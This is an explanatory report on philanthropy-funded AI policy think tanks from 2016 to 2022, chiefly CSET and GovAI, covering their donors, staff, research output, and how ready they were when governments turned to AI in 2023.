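# AI policy think tanks funded by philanthropy, 2016–2022, and how ready they were for 2023

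## Which think tanks were these, and who paid for them?

AI policy think tanks research how governments should deal with artificial intelligence and try to persuade officials to use their findings. Most of those covered here did not exist before 2016. Over the next six years, private foundations in the United States and Britain paid for new ones, some inside universities and some standalone, when AI was a minor subject for most governments.

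On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try. In the *Annual report 2022* of the European AI Fund, which pools foundation money for campaigning groups, Catherine Miller described how wonder gave way to worry about mass-produced disinformation and students' essays. Within a year of the release, Britain had held an international summit on AI safety, the American president had signed a long executive order on AI, and the European Union was close to passing its AI Act.

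Ben Garfinkel directs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank that began at Oxford University. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* he wrote that policymakers had woken to the subject "quite abruptly". He said most of their institutions did not know what to do, had few concrete proposals to choose from and were struggling to hire or train experts. GovAI supplies such experts, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But 28 countries did attend the summit, and their officials needed advice.

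### What a foundation's money buys

Think tanks write reports, as academics do, but on questions that officials have to decide. The largest of the new groups, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019, with plans fairly typical of think tank work. According to *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the grant page of its main funder, Open Philanthropy, CSET's staff would follow technology in other countries, write reports and briefings with practical options, and prepare people for policy jobs. That training can remain useful after the reports go out of date, because a trained analyst can move into a ministry and work on whatever comes up there.

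The source of funding affects what gets studied. Under a government contract, an agency typically sets the question and the deadline, which helps ensure that somebody wants the answer but leaves little room for questions no agency has asked. Company money is awkward when researchers are studying the company that provides it. A foundation can instead give general support for several years and let the researchers choose their topics. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, said in 2021 that this freed his staff from "short-term project deliverables". The AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the power of technology companies, also says its grants are generally not earmarked for particular projects. This freedom was valuable for work on AI policy because officials had barely begun to ask about the subject.

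It also has a price. A group with one large donor depends on that donor's continued interest, and on the donor's idea of what is important. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until her ouster in 2020, made the complaint when she launched her own institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a year later. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021) quoted her as writing that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy, and that if she antagonised a funder her colleagues could lose their jobs. DAIR therefore planned to earn a growing share of its income from consulting. (Consultants have clients, of course, and one can antagonise those too.)

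Many groups had a mix of funding sources. The *Funder list* of Data & Society, another institute that studies technology's social effects, includes Microsoft, the US National Science Foundation, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations for 2016. AI Now once took money from Microsoft Research and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks the funding of advocacy groups. AI Now has operated independently since mid-2022 and takes no corporate money.

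### Two families of donors

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was by far the largest donor. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Many donors in that movement prioritize catastrophic risks, and above all existential risk, which means human extinction or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. When Open Philanthropy explained its first grant to CSET, $55 million in January 2019, it listed among the most important risks from advanced AI both accidents and "emergent effects", which are effects that no single part of a system produces by itself, such as an arms race.

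GovAI drew on the same circle of funders. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it in 2018 within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and it left the university in 2021. In its review of 2021, GovAI reported raising $3.8 million and thanked Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, two smaller funds and an anonymous donor. GovAI told a reader who asked that this donor was a non-profit whose money came from outside the AI industry. The *Centre for the Governance of AI* page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, listed nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022.

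Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was also a large supporter of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group that advises government on extreme risks and helps place experts within government. The fund had given the centre over $2.8 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* page. This family also includes two smaller groups, the Legal Priorities Project and Epoch AI. The Legal Priorities Project grew out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School and does legal research on existential risk. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* describes the group's work as measuring trends in AI and forecasting where they lead. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI $1.96 million in its first year.

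These organizations had overlapping staff and advisers. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had come from Open Philanthropy and also sat on GovAI's advisory board. Jonas Schuett moved from the Legal Priorities Project to GovAI but stayed on the Project's board. An Open Philanthropy researcher advised Epoch. Such close ties make it easy to pass on findings and recruits, but they leave fewer people in a position to tell a colleague that a shared premise is wrong.

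The other group of donors cares about rights and the harms AI systems already cause. It includes Ford, MacArthur, the Open Society Foundations, Luminate and Britain's Nuffield Foundation. DAIR's press release, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), includes statements from four of its funders, none of whom mentions extinction. John Palfrey of MacArthur spoke of AI reinforcing racism and other discrimination. Allison Scott of the Kapor Center said biased algorithms hurt communities of colour in employment, policing, housing and health. In Brussels, the European AI Fund pooled money from 13 foundations. By the end of 2022 it had supported 30 groups, many of them pressing for fundamental rights in the AI Act.

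In 2018 the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, committed £5 million over five years to set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. The institute studies how data and AI affect the public, partly by convening citizen panels. The Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2022* (2023) shows that the foundation spent £2.7 million on the institute that year, about £1.6 million of it from its own unrestricted funds.

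One early centre fits neither family. The University of Cambridge (2016) announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a general funder of academic research. The centre's subject was the long-term impact of AI, which sounds like the first family's subject, but its money came from outside that family.

The families overlap in other ways too. GovAI's publications for 2021 include work on AI and inequality by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Donors on both sides also draw on technology fortunes. Pierre Omidyar, who founded Luminate, made his money from eBay. If Gebru is right about big philanthropy, her point applies to other donors as well as Open Philanthropy.

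The same donors also gave money to older think tanks that they had not created. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach on *Technology Roulette*, a report on technological risk by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It also made grants for AI work to RAND, a research organisation funded mainly by US government contracts since the 1940s.

| Group | Founded | Host | Main funder | Money or staff by 2022 | Subject |
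|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019 | Georgetown University | Open Philanthropy | Over $100m for 2019–2025; 50+ staff | Technology and national security |
| GovAI | 2018 | Oxford until 2021, then independent | Open Philanthropy | $3.8m raised in 2021 | Governance of advanced AI |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | University of Cambridge, with three partner universities | Leverhulme Trust | £10m grant | Long-term impact of AI |
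| AI Now Institute | 2017 | Independent since mid-2022 | Several foundations | No corporate money since mid-2022 | Corporate power and accountability |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 2018 | Nuffield Foundation | Nuffield Foundation | £2.7m spent in 2022 | Data and AI in society |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | By 2021; formerly Alpenglow | Independent | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $2.8m from that fund | Extreme risks |
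| DAIR | 2021 | Code for Science and Society, a non-profit | Ford, MacArthur and others | $3.7m raised | Harms to marginalised communities |
| Legal Priorities Project | 2019–20 | Independent | Various grants | About $1.1m spent in 2022; staff equal to 6.1 full-time posts | Law and existential risk |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit | Open Philanthropy | $1.96m grant; 13 staff | Trends in AI |
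| CNAS (older body) | 2007 | Independent | Many donors | Open Philanthropy paid for outreach on one report | Defence and security |
| RAND (older body) | 1948 | Independent | US government contracts | Some Open Philanthropy grants | Defence and public policy |

These sums are only roughly comparable because they measure different things (a multi-year commitment, a year's spending, a single grant), but CSET had by far the most money. Without it, the two families, catastrophe researchers and ethicists, look similar in size. DAIR started with nearly as much as GovAI raised in the same year, and Ada's yearly spending was well above that of the Legal Priorities Project. The rights-minded foundations have also kept giving. Ten of them now back a joint programme called Humanity AI, and the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for AI Now.

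### Four parts of readiness

A group was ready for 2023 if it had four things when officials asked for help: finished analysis, trained people, officials' trust, and the money and staff to answer new questions quickly. A group could easily have some of these without the others.

Finished analysis is the easiest evidence of readiness to check, because reports have dates. CSET had published more than 120 reports by August 2021. That October, GovAI researchers and colleagues published a survey of the legal powers the US government already had to shape AI. An official two years later would have had such a survey ready to use. But a large number of papers doesn't prove that a think tank was ready, since the papers may address questions that never come up.

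Training people takes longer than writing papers and is hard to speed up in an emergency. GovAI's fellowship, which brings newcomers to Oxford for three months of supervised research, took 12 people in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Most of the 2023 fellows arrived too late to help with preparations for that year, though they may have been useful later.

Before ChatGPT, two regulators showed their trust in groups from the rights family by asking for their help unprompted. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, invited AI Now's leaders to advise it in 2021. Britain's data protection regulator asked Ada to reconvene its citizens' panel on biometrics, the technology that identifies people by their faces or other bodily traits, to review the regulator's proposals.

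Spare capacity was what these think tanks most often lacked. The Legal Priorities Project had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers in 2022. It advertised three positions early that year but made only one hire, because most of the well-qualified applicants were new to its subject. Unrestricted funding lets a director move staff to a new question without asking a donor first, but it cannot quickly increase the number of senior AI lawyers.

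### What counts as evidence of use

A group can be well prepared and still have nobody read its work, and a government may adopt an idea that several groups had at the same time. Evidence that a government used a group's work comes in four grades. The strongest is an official text that cites the work or plainly follows it. The second is an official's statement that the work helped, the third is a former member of the group's staff holding the responsible government post, and the weakest is the group's own claim.

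Anyone can check an official text for citations, but a citation may have been added after the decision was made, so it counts for more when the text also adopts something distinctive from the cited work. Where there is no citation, dates matter a great deal. GovAI's report for 2023 mentions its research on "know-your-customer" checks, under which companies that rent out compute (the chips and computing time that AI models need) would verify who their customers are. It adds that the US government was exploring such measures, but the government document it links to dates from January 2021, about two years before the earliest research the report covers. GovAI does not claim that its research inspired the document, though a hurried reader could easily think it did.

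An official's account is good evidence when the official is named and can say what changed. Much of the praise that think tanks report comes from unnamed officials and doesn't say what changed. The Legal Priorities Project, for example, wrote that policymakers in several jurisdictions had found its research useful, but it didn't name any of them. Officials may also praise a group out of politeness. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, praised Ada's contribution in April 2022, but he was speaking at Ada's own event.

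By 2021, people from CSET had taken jobs at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. That was a real achievement for a two-year-old think tank, and it shows that a route for its ideas into government existed. We can't tell from these moves whether the former staff used CSET's research in their new jobs, or whether their employers hired them for views they already shared.

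A group's own claim is the weakest evidence of its influence because the people making it usually need money. GovAI, for example, uses its report to tell readers where to donate. Some claims point to better evidence. CSET listed citations by the White House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and anyone who finds those citations has the best kind of evidence. Other claims are weaker than they sound. GovAI notes that expert testimony to Congress cited one of its papers, but a citation by a witness is not a citation by the government. The Nuffield Foundation, unusually, admits that it cannot always tie the interim outcomes it measures, such as effects on policy, to any lasting benefit for the public.

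This ranking is biased towards work that leaves a public trace, but some of the most useful advice is confidential. A memo may never be cited, even if it persuaded a minister. GovAI wrote memos for British officials in 2023 and lent staff to their department through secondments, which are temporary government postings in which another organisation remains the employer.

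## Why did a foundation spend $55 million to start CSET?

In January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to a think tank with no record at all. It also published its reasons and its doubts, so we can compare both with what happened. (CSET's staff read the text before publication, so these are presumably doubts that neither side minded printing.)

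### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy believed AI was one of very few areas of science that might change the world. It expected the change to be mostly good but worried about accidents and deliberate misuse. If research kept moving quickly, people would increasingly ask governments to act. Governments might then spend heavily or regulate, and either could do a lot of good or a lot of harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019.

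That uncertainty helps explain why the foundation paid for a think tank rather than a campaign. A donor who expects important decisions, but can't say what they will be about, has no particular law to campaign for and does better to pay for people who will understand the subject when the time comes. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, made the case more simply when Georgetown University announced the centre, saying that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply.

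The foundation also thought that national security circles were wrong to equate technological superiority with safety, relying on Richard Danzig's argument in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). The usual case for superiority is that enemies are less likely to attack a country with much better weapons. Danzig replied that this deters people who mean harm but does not prevent accidents. New military technologies are complex and opaque, they interact in unplanned ways, and rivals soon acquire them, often with lower safety standards. An American lead should therefore be expected to raise the risk that someone loses control of one of these technologies.

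Danzig had little faith in the standard remedy of keeping a human in the loop. He wanted the Pentagon to plan for failures and design systems that recover from them. He also wanted the United States to work with its opponents on accident reporting, shared controls and treaties.

Open Philanthropy applied this argument to AI. It worried about arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks early because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits. Officials could make such outcomes much more likely by thinking only about staying ahead, or less likely by taking accidents seriously.

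Informing officials better is a reasonable goal, but a security think tank would not obviously make them more cautious. Officials who want to beat China will ask its analysts how to do it, and the analysts have every reason to answer. CSET has since studied how AI systems fail, as its funder hoped. It also has a line of research called "Compete", and in April 2025 it held a symposium entitled *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, a theme that fits poorly with Danzig's warning.

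The rest of the case was about Matheny. He had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, and he sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. He had also worked for years in global health, and the foundation believed that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. Few people with his security credentials had that background and interest. The foundation asked defence, intelligence and policy leaders about him, but they spoke on condition of anonymity, so outsiders can't judge the references.

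The foundation called its approach "hits-based", meaning it would accept many failed grants if a few succeeded on a large scale. CSET's grant was large by the foundation's standards, partly because a new centre needs a long commitment to get started.

### Four doubts, and what became of them

Open Philanthropy admitted that the grant might be premature. People understood the benefits and risks of advanced AI poorly in 2019, so advisers risked having little useful to say. In a 2025 interview with CSET, the center's Helen Toner recalled that analysts once had to choose between concrete questions about fairly basic systems and abstract speculation about advanced ones. CSET did much of its early work on concrete questions, such as who makes the chips and where the skilled workers come from.

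The grant turned out to be well timed. ChatGPT appeared in the fourth year of the five-year grant, when CSET had both staff and publications. CSET (2023) says its May 2021 research on automated disinformation gave policymakers an 18-month head start. The timing was partly luck. If chatbots had taken off in 2027, the original grant would have run out before most officials took an interest.

The foundation also feared that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and so bring on harmful regulation or "heavy government involvement," though it trusted CSET to communicate carefully. Congress passed no general law regulating AI during those five years, but the government did become heavily involved in the chips that AI runs on. CSET says its work informed more than one administration's thinking on how to limit China's access to chipmaking equipment. People who think these limits slow a dangerous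 competitor will count that as a success, while others think the limits give China a reason to race. If the critics are right, and so is CSET's claim of influence, CSET contributed to one of the dangers its funder wanted to reduce.

According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, the center provides data and analysis and does "not advocate for policies", though its researchers may assess which actions would promote security. The distinction is a fine one, and in its 2023 annual report CSET noted that President Biden's order on American investment abroad reflected some of the policies its researchers had recommended.

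Open Philanthropy's most specific doubt was about Matheny. It wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in 2021, joining the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. Dewey Murdick, who had built CSET's data team, replaced him, at first as interim director according to CNAS's *Dr. Dewey Murdick*. In August 2021, Open Philanthropy agreed to give CSET another $38.92 million.

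Open Philanthropy's published explanation for the new grant is a few sentences long and doesn't mention the change of director, so it doesn't show how hard the funder reconsidered. Perhaps CSET no longer depended on its founder, or perhaps Open Philanthropy saw his departure as a success, since one of CSET's original goals was to prepare people for important policy jobs. Murdick favoured the first explanation. In *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, a report in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, he called the first grant "basically a risk" and the new one a validation of the centre's work.

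Finally, the foundation expected that CSET, like any new organisation, would run into problems nobody had anticipated. Its list of possible problems did not include how CSET would eventually replace the foundation's funding.

### What the money built

The long commitment let CSET hire people before it knew exactly what they would work on. CSET takes some of its topics from questions that officials bring to it and others from gaps that its staff notice. Murdick told The Hoya that, without short-term deliverables, researchers could spend enough time on a subject to learn things "that are not easily available".

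Much of this work depended on staff a small policy institute could not normally afford. CSET employed data scientists, software engineers and survey specialists alongside its policy analysts. By the end of 2023, its translation service had translated 510 documents, most of them Chinese, and published 192 of them. A group funded by one short project at a time would have struggled to keep such a team together.

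The founding staff included several former government officials. William Hannas had been a senior China analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency. Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, and Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber policy planning at the Pentagon. James Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. Toner had instead spent time in Beijing studying Chinese AI.

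People with these backgrounds knew what a busy official would read, and many officials already knew them. That gave a new think tank some of the trust that others take years to earn. But it also meant CSET drew heavily on the circles whose habits of thought Danzig had criticised. The seven early colleagues of Matheny's whom the foundation named included former officials, scholars and a consultant, but nobody from the civil rights groups that other donors were supporting.

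Georgetown University won the centre over several other leading universities, and credited its place in Washington's policy community and its commitment to ethics. The arrangement also had practical advantages, because many Georgetown alumni work in policy and more than 70 students had helped with research by the autumn of 2021. The university's conflict-of-interest rules also cover CSET's staff.

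One dominant donor could have shaped CSET's findings. Toner says CSET has no "house view" and that its researchers can disagree even on contentious subjects. A CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers provides some evidence for this. CSET concluded from it that the main resource in AI was people, an inconvenient result for anyone who thinks progress depends above all on compute. But this shows only that CSET could publish an unfashionable answer. A donor is more likely to influence which questions researchers ask, and CSET's funder had chosen the field, AI and security, before CSET hired most of its researchers.

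By August 2021, CSET had published more than 120 reports, about four a month, and its full-time staff had grown to more than 50. CSET also listed the National Security Commission on AI and the Congressional Research Service among the official bodies that had cited its work. The commission's citation deserves less weight because Matheny was one of the commissioners. The Research Service writes background papers for members of Congress, so its citation is better evidence that CSET's work was reaching them, though it doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

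CSET reported more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" for 2023, but about half of these were media interviews or quotations.

### Three grants and two totals

Open Philanthropy's records show three grants to CSET:

| Date | Amount | Stated term |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million | Five years |
| January 2021 | $8 million | None given |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million | Three years |

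The grants add up to $101.92 million. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, also records the amount of the last grant in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*.

CSET, however, announced the August 2021 increase as $42 million, and The Hoya repeated that figure. Added to the two earlier grants, it would bring the total to $105 million. Both CSET and the newspaper said only that the total was more than $100 million, which is true with either figure for the increase.

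Nobody has publicly explained the difference of $3.08 million, which is too large to be rounding. CSET wrote of "agreements", in the plural, between the foundation and the university, so its figure may include a smaller sum that the foundation recorded elsewhere, though this is a guess. People also tend to forget the $8 million grant. Murdick called the August money the "second funding", while The Hoya correctly counted it as the third round. Without the $8 million, the two larger grants add up to less than $100 million.

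Spread evenly over the seven years from 2019 to 2025, $101.92 million comes to about $14.6 million a year, nearly four times what GovAI raised from all its donors in 2021.

### CSET after its founding grants

CSET had 63 full-time staff in 2023 and was already planning to find other donors. The following year it began courting more industry leaders and philanthropists, according to Murdick in CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The sums on offer were much smaller. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a one-year grant of $275,000 in October 2024, and CSET would have needed more than 50 of those to match Open Philanthropy's yearly average. Toner replaced Murdick on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, and by August 2026 her staff page, CSET's *Helen Toner*, no longer listed her as interim. Craig Falls and Google's charity, Google.org,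 topped CSET's list of donors for 2025, with at least $1 million each (CSET, 2026). Open Philanthropy was not on that year's list, though it remains CSET's largest donor overall. The list also included Danzig, who gave less than $15,000, and Nvidia, whose chips are subject to the export controls that CSET studies. Companies can also buy memberships, some of which include private CSET briefings. In July 2026 CSET's *Our Team* listed 49 people, not counting affiliates and non-resident fellows.

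## What did GovAI study before 2023?

GovAI's questions came from academics who wanted to know how AI far more capable than any that existed then would affect world politics, whereas CSET took some of its questions from officials. GovAI and its predecessors had worked on this for six years before GovAI set up a team, in August 2022, to work out what governments should do about such AI in the near term.

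### From Yale to Oxford, and out again

GovAI grew out of a research group on the global politics of AI that started in 2016 at Yale, where Allan Dafoe taught. An Oxford programme followed in 2017 and became GovAI in 2018. It was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, where academics under the philosopher Nick Bostrom studied humanity's long-term prospects. For 2020, GovAI reported nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. That year it produced two major reports, 15 academic publications, a syllabus and five opinion pieces or blog posts.

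In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. Oxford said he could not hold both posts and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment, so GovAI decided to become an independent non-profit. Its staff had already considered doing so. They expected less administration outside the university, and most of GovAI's members worked elsewhere. Dafoe became president and Ben Garfinkel became acting director.

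GovAI was much smaller than CSET. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million and two smaller funds had together added more than $770,000, according to the EA Forum. Open Philanthropy had committed more than 30 times as much to CSET. The gap in staff was smaller, since CSET had just over 50 full-time employees in 2021. The funding figures probably exaggerate the difference, because CSET's grants had to last until 2025 and the Forum's total may leave out support that reached GovAI through the Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023 alone, more than Open Philanthropy had given it by July 2022.

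### A map of the field

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out a research agenda for a subject that hardly any scholars were working on. Dafoe distinguished governance from AI safety, which deals with the technical question of how to build AI. Governance deals with the institutions around the people who build and use AI, and with whether those people have the incentives, time and training to do so well.

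Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading AI company sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could build systems within 6 to 24 months that are superhuman in fields such as persuasion, cyber operations or AI research. He asked what the company, its government and everyone else would need to know by then, and he wanted researchers to start on the answers early. He divided the work into three areas, which he explained by comparison with building a city.

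The "technical landscape" covers what AI could do, how fast it will improve given more compute, data and talent, and how hard it is to make safe. "AI politics" covers what companies, governments and the public want, where those aims conflict, and how the groups might harm one another. "Ideal governance" is the arrangement people would choose if they could cooperate.

Someone using Dafoe's scheme to assess a proposal to license the most powerful AI models would ask three questions, each needing its own answer: whether an outside inspector can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, whether licensing would lead rival countries to race ahead, and who ought to have the power to refuse a licence.

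Dafoe was most worried about four dangers:

- Rulers could use AI surveillance, manipulation and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow.
- Great powers could stumble into war, or start one to stop a rival from pulling ahead.
- Companies or states could build superhuman systems whose aims conflict with human values.
- Competition could force everyone, little by little, to give up what they care about in order to keep up.

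He said he focused on extreme risks partly because his readers did, many of them effective altruists, and that his focus did not necessarily mean such risks were likely. His colleagues did not accept every argument that AI could be catastrophic either. In a 2020 podcast, Garfinkel complained that the classic arguments often relied on vague abstractions and toy thought experiments, though he still thought the field was worth working in.

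The agenda listed many questions, and Dafoe warned readers not to expect strong advice about which to prioritize. His simplest rule of thumb was to start with whichever questions interested them, which is good advice for a doctoral student but doesn't help a civil servant much.

Dafoe evidently saw the gap, because the slides for his 2019 talk (Dafoe, 2019) have a fourth heading, policy, which he defined as turning long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. But he also had a reason for spreading the work widely. He argued in GovAI's report for 2020 that the field should build up many kinds of expertise because nobody knew what form the problem would take. Open Philanthropy had reasoned similarly about CSET.

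GovAI's publications covered a wide range of subjects. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe, for instance, studied the 1940s plans for international control of nuclear technology. They found that radical schemes can win broad support when people face a technology that threatens their existence, but that this support can be fragile and cynical.

### China's plans and Americans' opinions

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, used his own translations of Chinese documents to correct four common misconceptions about China's AI efforts. Those efforts began before the plan, since the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. Ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests, so Beijing did not direct everything. Chinese researchers did discuss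 safety and ethics, and China was not ahead in AI.

To support that last point, Ding built an index from four drivers of AI progress: chips, data, research and the commercial industry. For each, he looked for figures that would give a country's share of the world total, then combined the shares into a score out of 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33, with China ahead only in data.

Readers could use the index to test the common belief that China's data would outweigh everything else. Ding calculated that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries to draw level. He called the index a first estimate and said that the relative sizes mattered more than the exact numbers. The scores are long out of date, but anyone can repeat the exercise with newer figures and different weights.

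An official who read Ding in 2018 would have learned that America was well ahead of China in AI, and would have had less reason to panic. Ding translated Chinese writing on AI policy on a small scale, and CSET later did the same with a staff of translators.

GovAI also studied opinion in the United States. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 about AI and how to govern it, and published the full results in 2019. They and several colleagues later surveyed 524 machine learning researchers and compared their answers with the public's. Such surveys become more useful over time because researchers can't go back and ask people what they thought before ChatGPT. GovAI (2024) listed among its recent work new survey results whose title claimed that Americans and Europeans "overwhelmingly and increasingly" wanted careful management of AI, an increase that can only be shown by comparison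 with earlier measurements.

### The Windfall Clause

GovAI's most fully worked-out idea before 2023 was a contract in which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reached about 1% of the world's annual economic output. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* because they worried that AI might put people out of work while a handful of companies collected most of the gains.

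The amount owed depends on a company's profits as a share of world output, and each rate applies only to the slice of profit within its bracket, as with income tax. Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this slice | Amount owed |
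|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The rates never reach 100%, so a company always keeps more by earning more and has no reason to hold its profits down. Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, when its profits were about 0.06% of world output. The report found only one existing company above the first threshold, the oil producer Saudi Aramco.

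*The Windfall Clause* argues that companies have reason to sign because a windfall is improbable, so the promise has a low expected cost when they make it, and it may earn them goodwill from employees, customers and governments. The paper uses the same point to argue that directors could lawfully agree to the clause under American corporate law.

But a promise that costs a company little to make may later require it to pay $488 billion, and a company that owes that much can afford to fight the obligation in court. O'Keefe and his colleagues anticipated this. They included the 1% bracket partly so that companies would get used to paying, and so that a company that had already paid would find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

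A tax would not need the company's consent, and *The Windfall Clause* supports public solutions too. It argues for the clause on the grounds that taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, while donations could go anywhere. The paper leaves open who would distribute the money and presents its rates as a sketch, not a firm proposal. OpenAI, an obvious candidate to sign, helped fund the research, and GovAI listed O'Keefe as working there. GovAI says the clause inspired a project on shared prosperity at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together.

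### Who gets to use a powerful model?

People who find a flaw in software often publish it so that the maker can fix it. In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers should not assume the same logic holds for them, because publication will sometimes help attackers more than defenders. The maker of a web browser may repair a published flaw within days, but there is no quick way to repair people's willingness to believe a convincing fake.

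Structured access is a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it private. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, and users send it requests over the internet. OpenAI released GPT-3, a text-writing model, this way in 2020, and Shevlane studied the arrangement. The developer can set conditions, watch for misuse, cut off users who abuse the model and tighten the rules after a mistake. If it publishes the model's files instead, anyone can copy them and the developer loses these controls.

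The drawback of structured access is that the company decides which outside researchers may examine the model and how closely, and it may tell the public very little about how customers use the model. A government that favoured this approach would therefore have to decide whether to require some independent access as well.

GovAI's researchers applied similar thinking to personal data. Andrew Trask and colleagues used the term "structured transparency" for systems that let people use sensitive information for one purpose without exposing it to others. During the pandemic, Shevlane, Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in the Washington Post that a well-designed contact-tracing app could warn people that they had been near an infected person without giving the authorities a record of their movements.

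### The Policy Team

On 1 August 2022, Markus Anderljung wrote in *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* that the field needed "more rigorous work" on what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years. Dafoe had described the same gap on a slide three years earlier. Anderljung, who was to lead the team, had advised on AI regulation during a secondment to Britain's Cabinet Office, according to his GovAI staff page, *Markus Anderljung*.

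The team had three members and three subjects. Lennart Heim studied compute, including whether governments could use control over chips to monitor what AI systems can do, restrict access to them or pick out risky ones for inspection. Jonas Schuett studied corporate governance, including the design of ethics boards and how directors supervise managers. The team would also study regulation, including whether laws should single out foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build other products on. GovAI hoped to hire two more people and expected to leave most advocacy to others.

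GovAI set up the team four months before ChatGPT came out, so it cannot have been responding to the public excitement, and governments soon took up the subjects it chose. But three people can't finish much policy research in four months. The team planned, among other things, to pick a possible event, such as an American investment in AI on the scale of the Apollo programme, and work out how to prepare for it. GovAI published its best-known papers on regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in 2023.

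### What could an official have enacted?

Looking back on 2023, Garfinkel wrote that "in many ways" it was the moment for which GovAI had been "preparing for years". Whether that is right depends on what counts as preparation. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, separates work that clarifies the problem from work that identifies options for dealing with it. Concrete proposals go a step further, since they tell somebody what to do. Most of GovAI's main work before 2023 stops short of that:

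| Work | Year | Kind of work | What an official could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's report on China | 2018 | Clarifies the problem | Correct mistaken beliefs about a rival |
| Dafoe's research agenda | 2018 | Clarifies the problem | Commission research |
| Survey of Americans | 2019 | Clarifies the problem | Judge public support for a policy |
| Windfall Clause | 2020 | Option, for companies | Encourage companies to sign |
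| Structured access | From 2020 | Option, mainly for companies | Press developers to keep control of risky models |
| Submission to the European Commission | 2020 | Proposal | Adopt its recommendations on planned AI rules |
| *AI Policy Levers* | 2021 | Option, for the US government | Use a power the law already provides |
| Policy Team announcement | 2022 | Plan for future proposals | Wait |

*AI Policy Levers*, the survey of existing legal powers, would have been the most useful paper for an American official in a hurry. For each power, it explained the legal basis, how the government had used it and how plausibly it could apply to AI. The submission to the European Commission is the clearest case of GovAI telling a government what to put in rules it was preparing. Anderljung and Jade Leung also helped write the AI chapter of a 2021 British report on extreme risks.

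When a reader asked in 2021 whether GovAI would go on studying regulation with a DeepMind employee as co-leader, GovAI's Anderljung replied that it would, but that most of its work so far had been "fairly foundational". He added that it had produced more research with fairly concrete advice for policymakers in the previous year or two. GovAI also had some access to officials. In its 2019 *About us*, it said that it actively advised governments and that its researchers had spoken at events involving the European Commission, the House of Lords and the US Congress, though speaking at events does not show that they changed policy.

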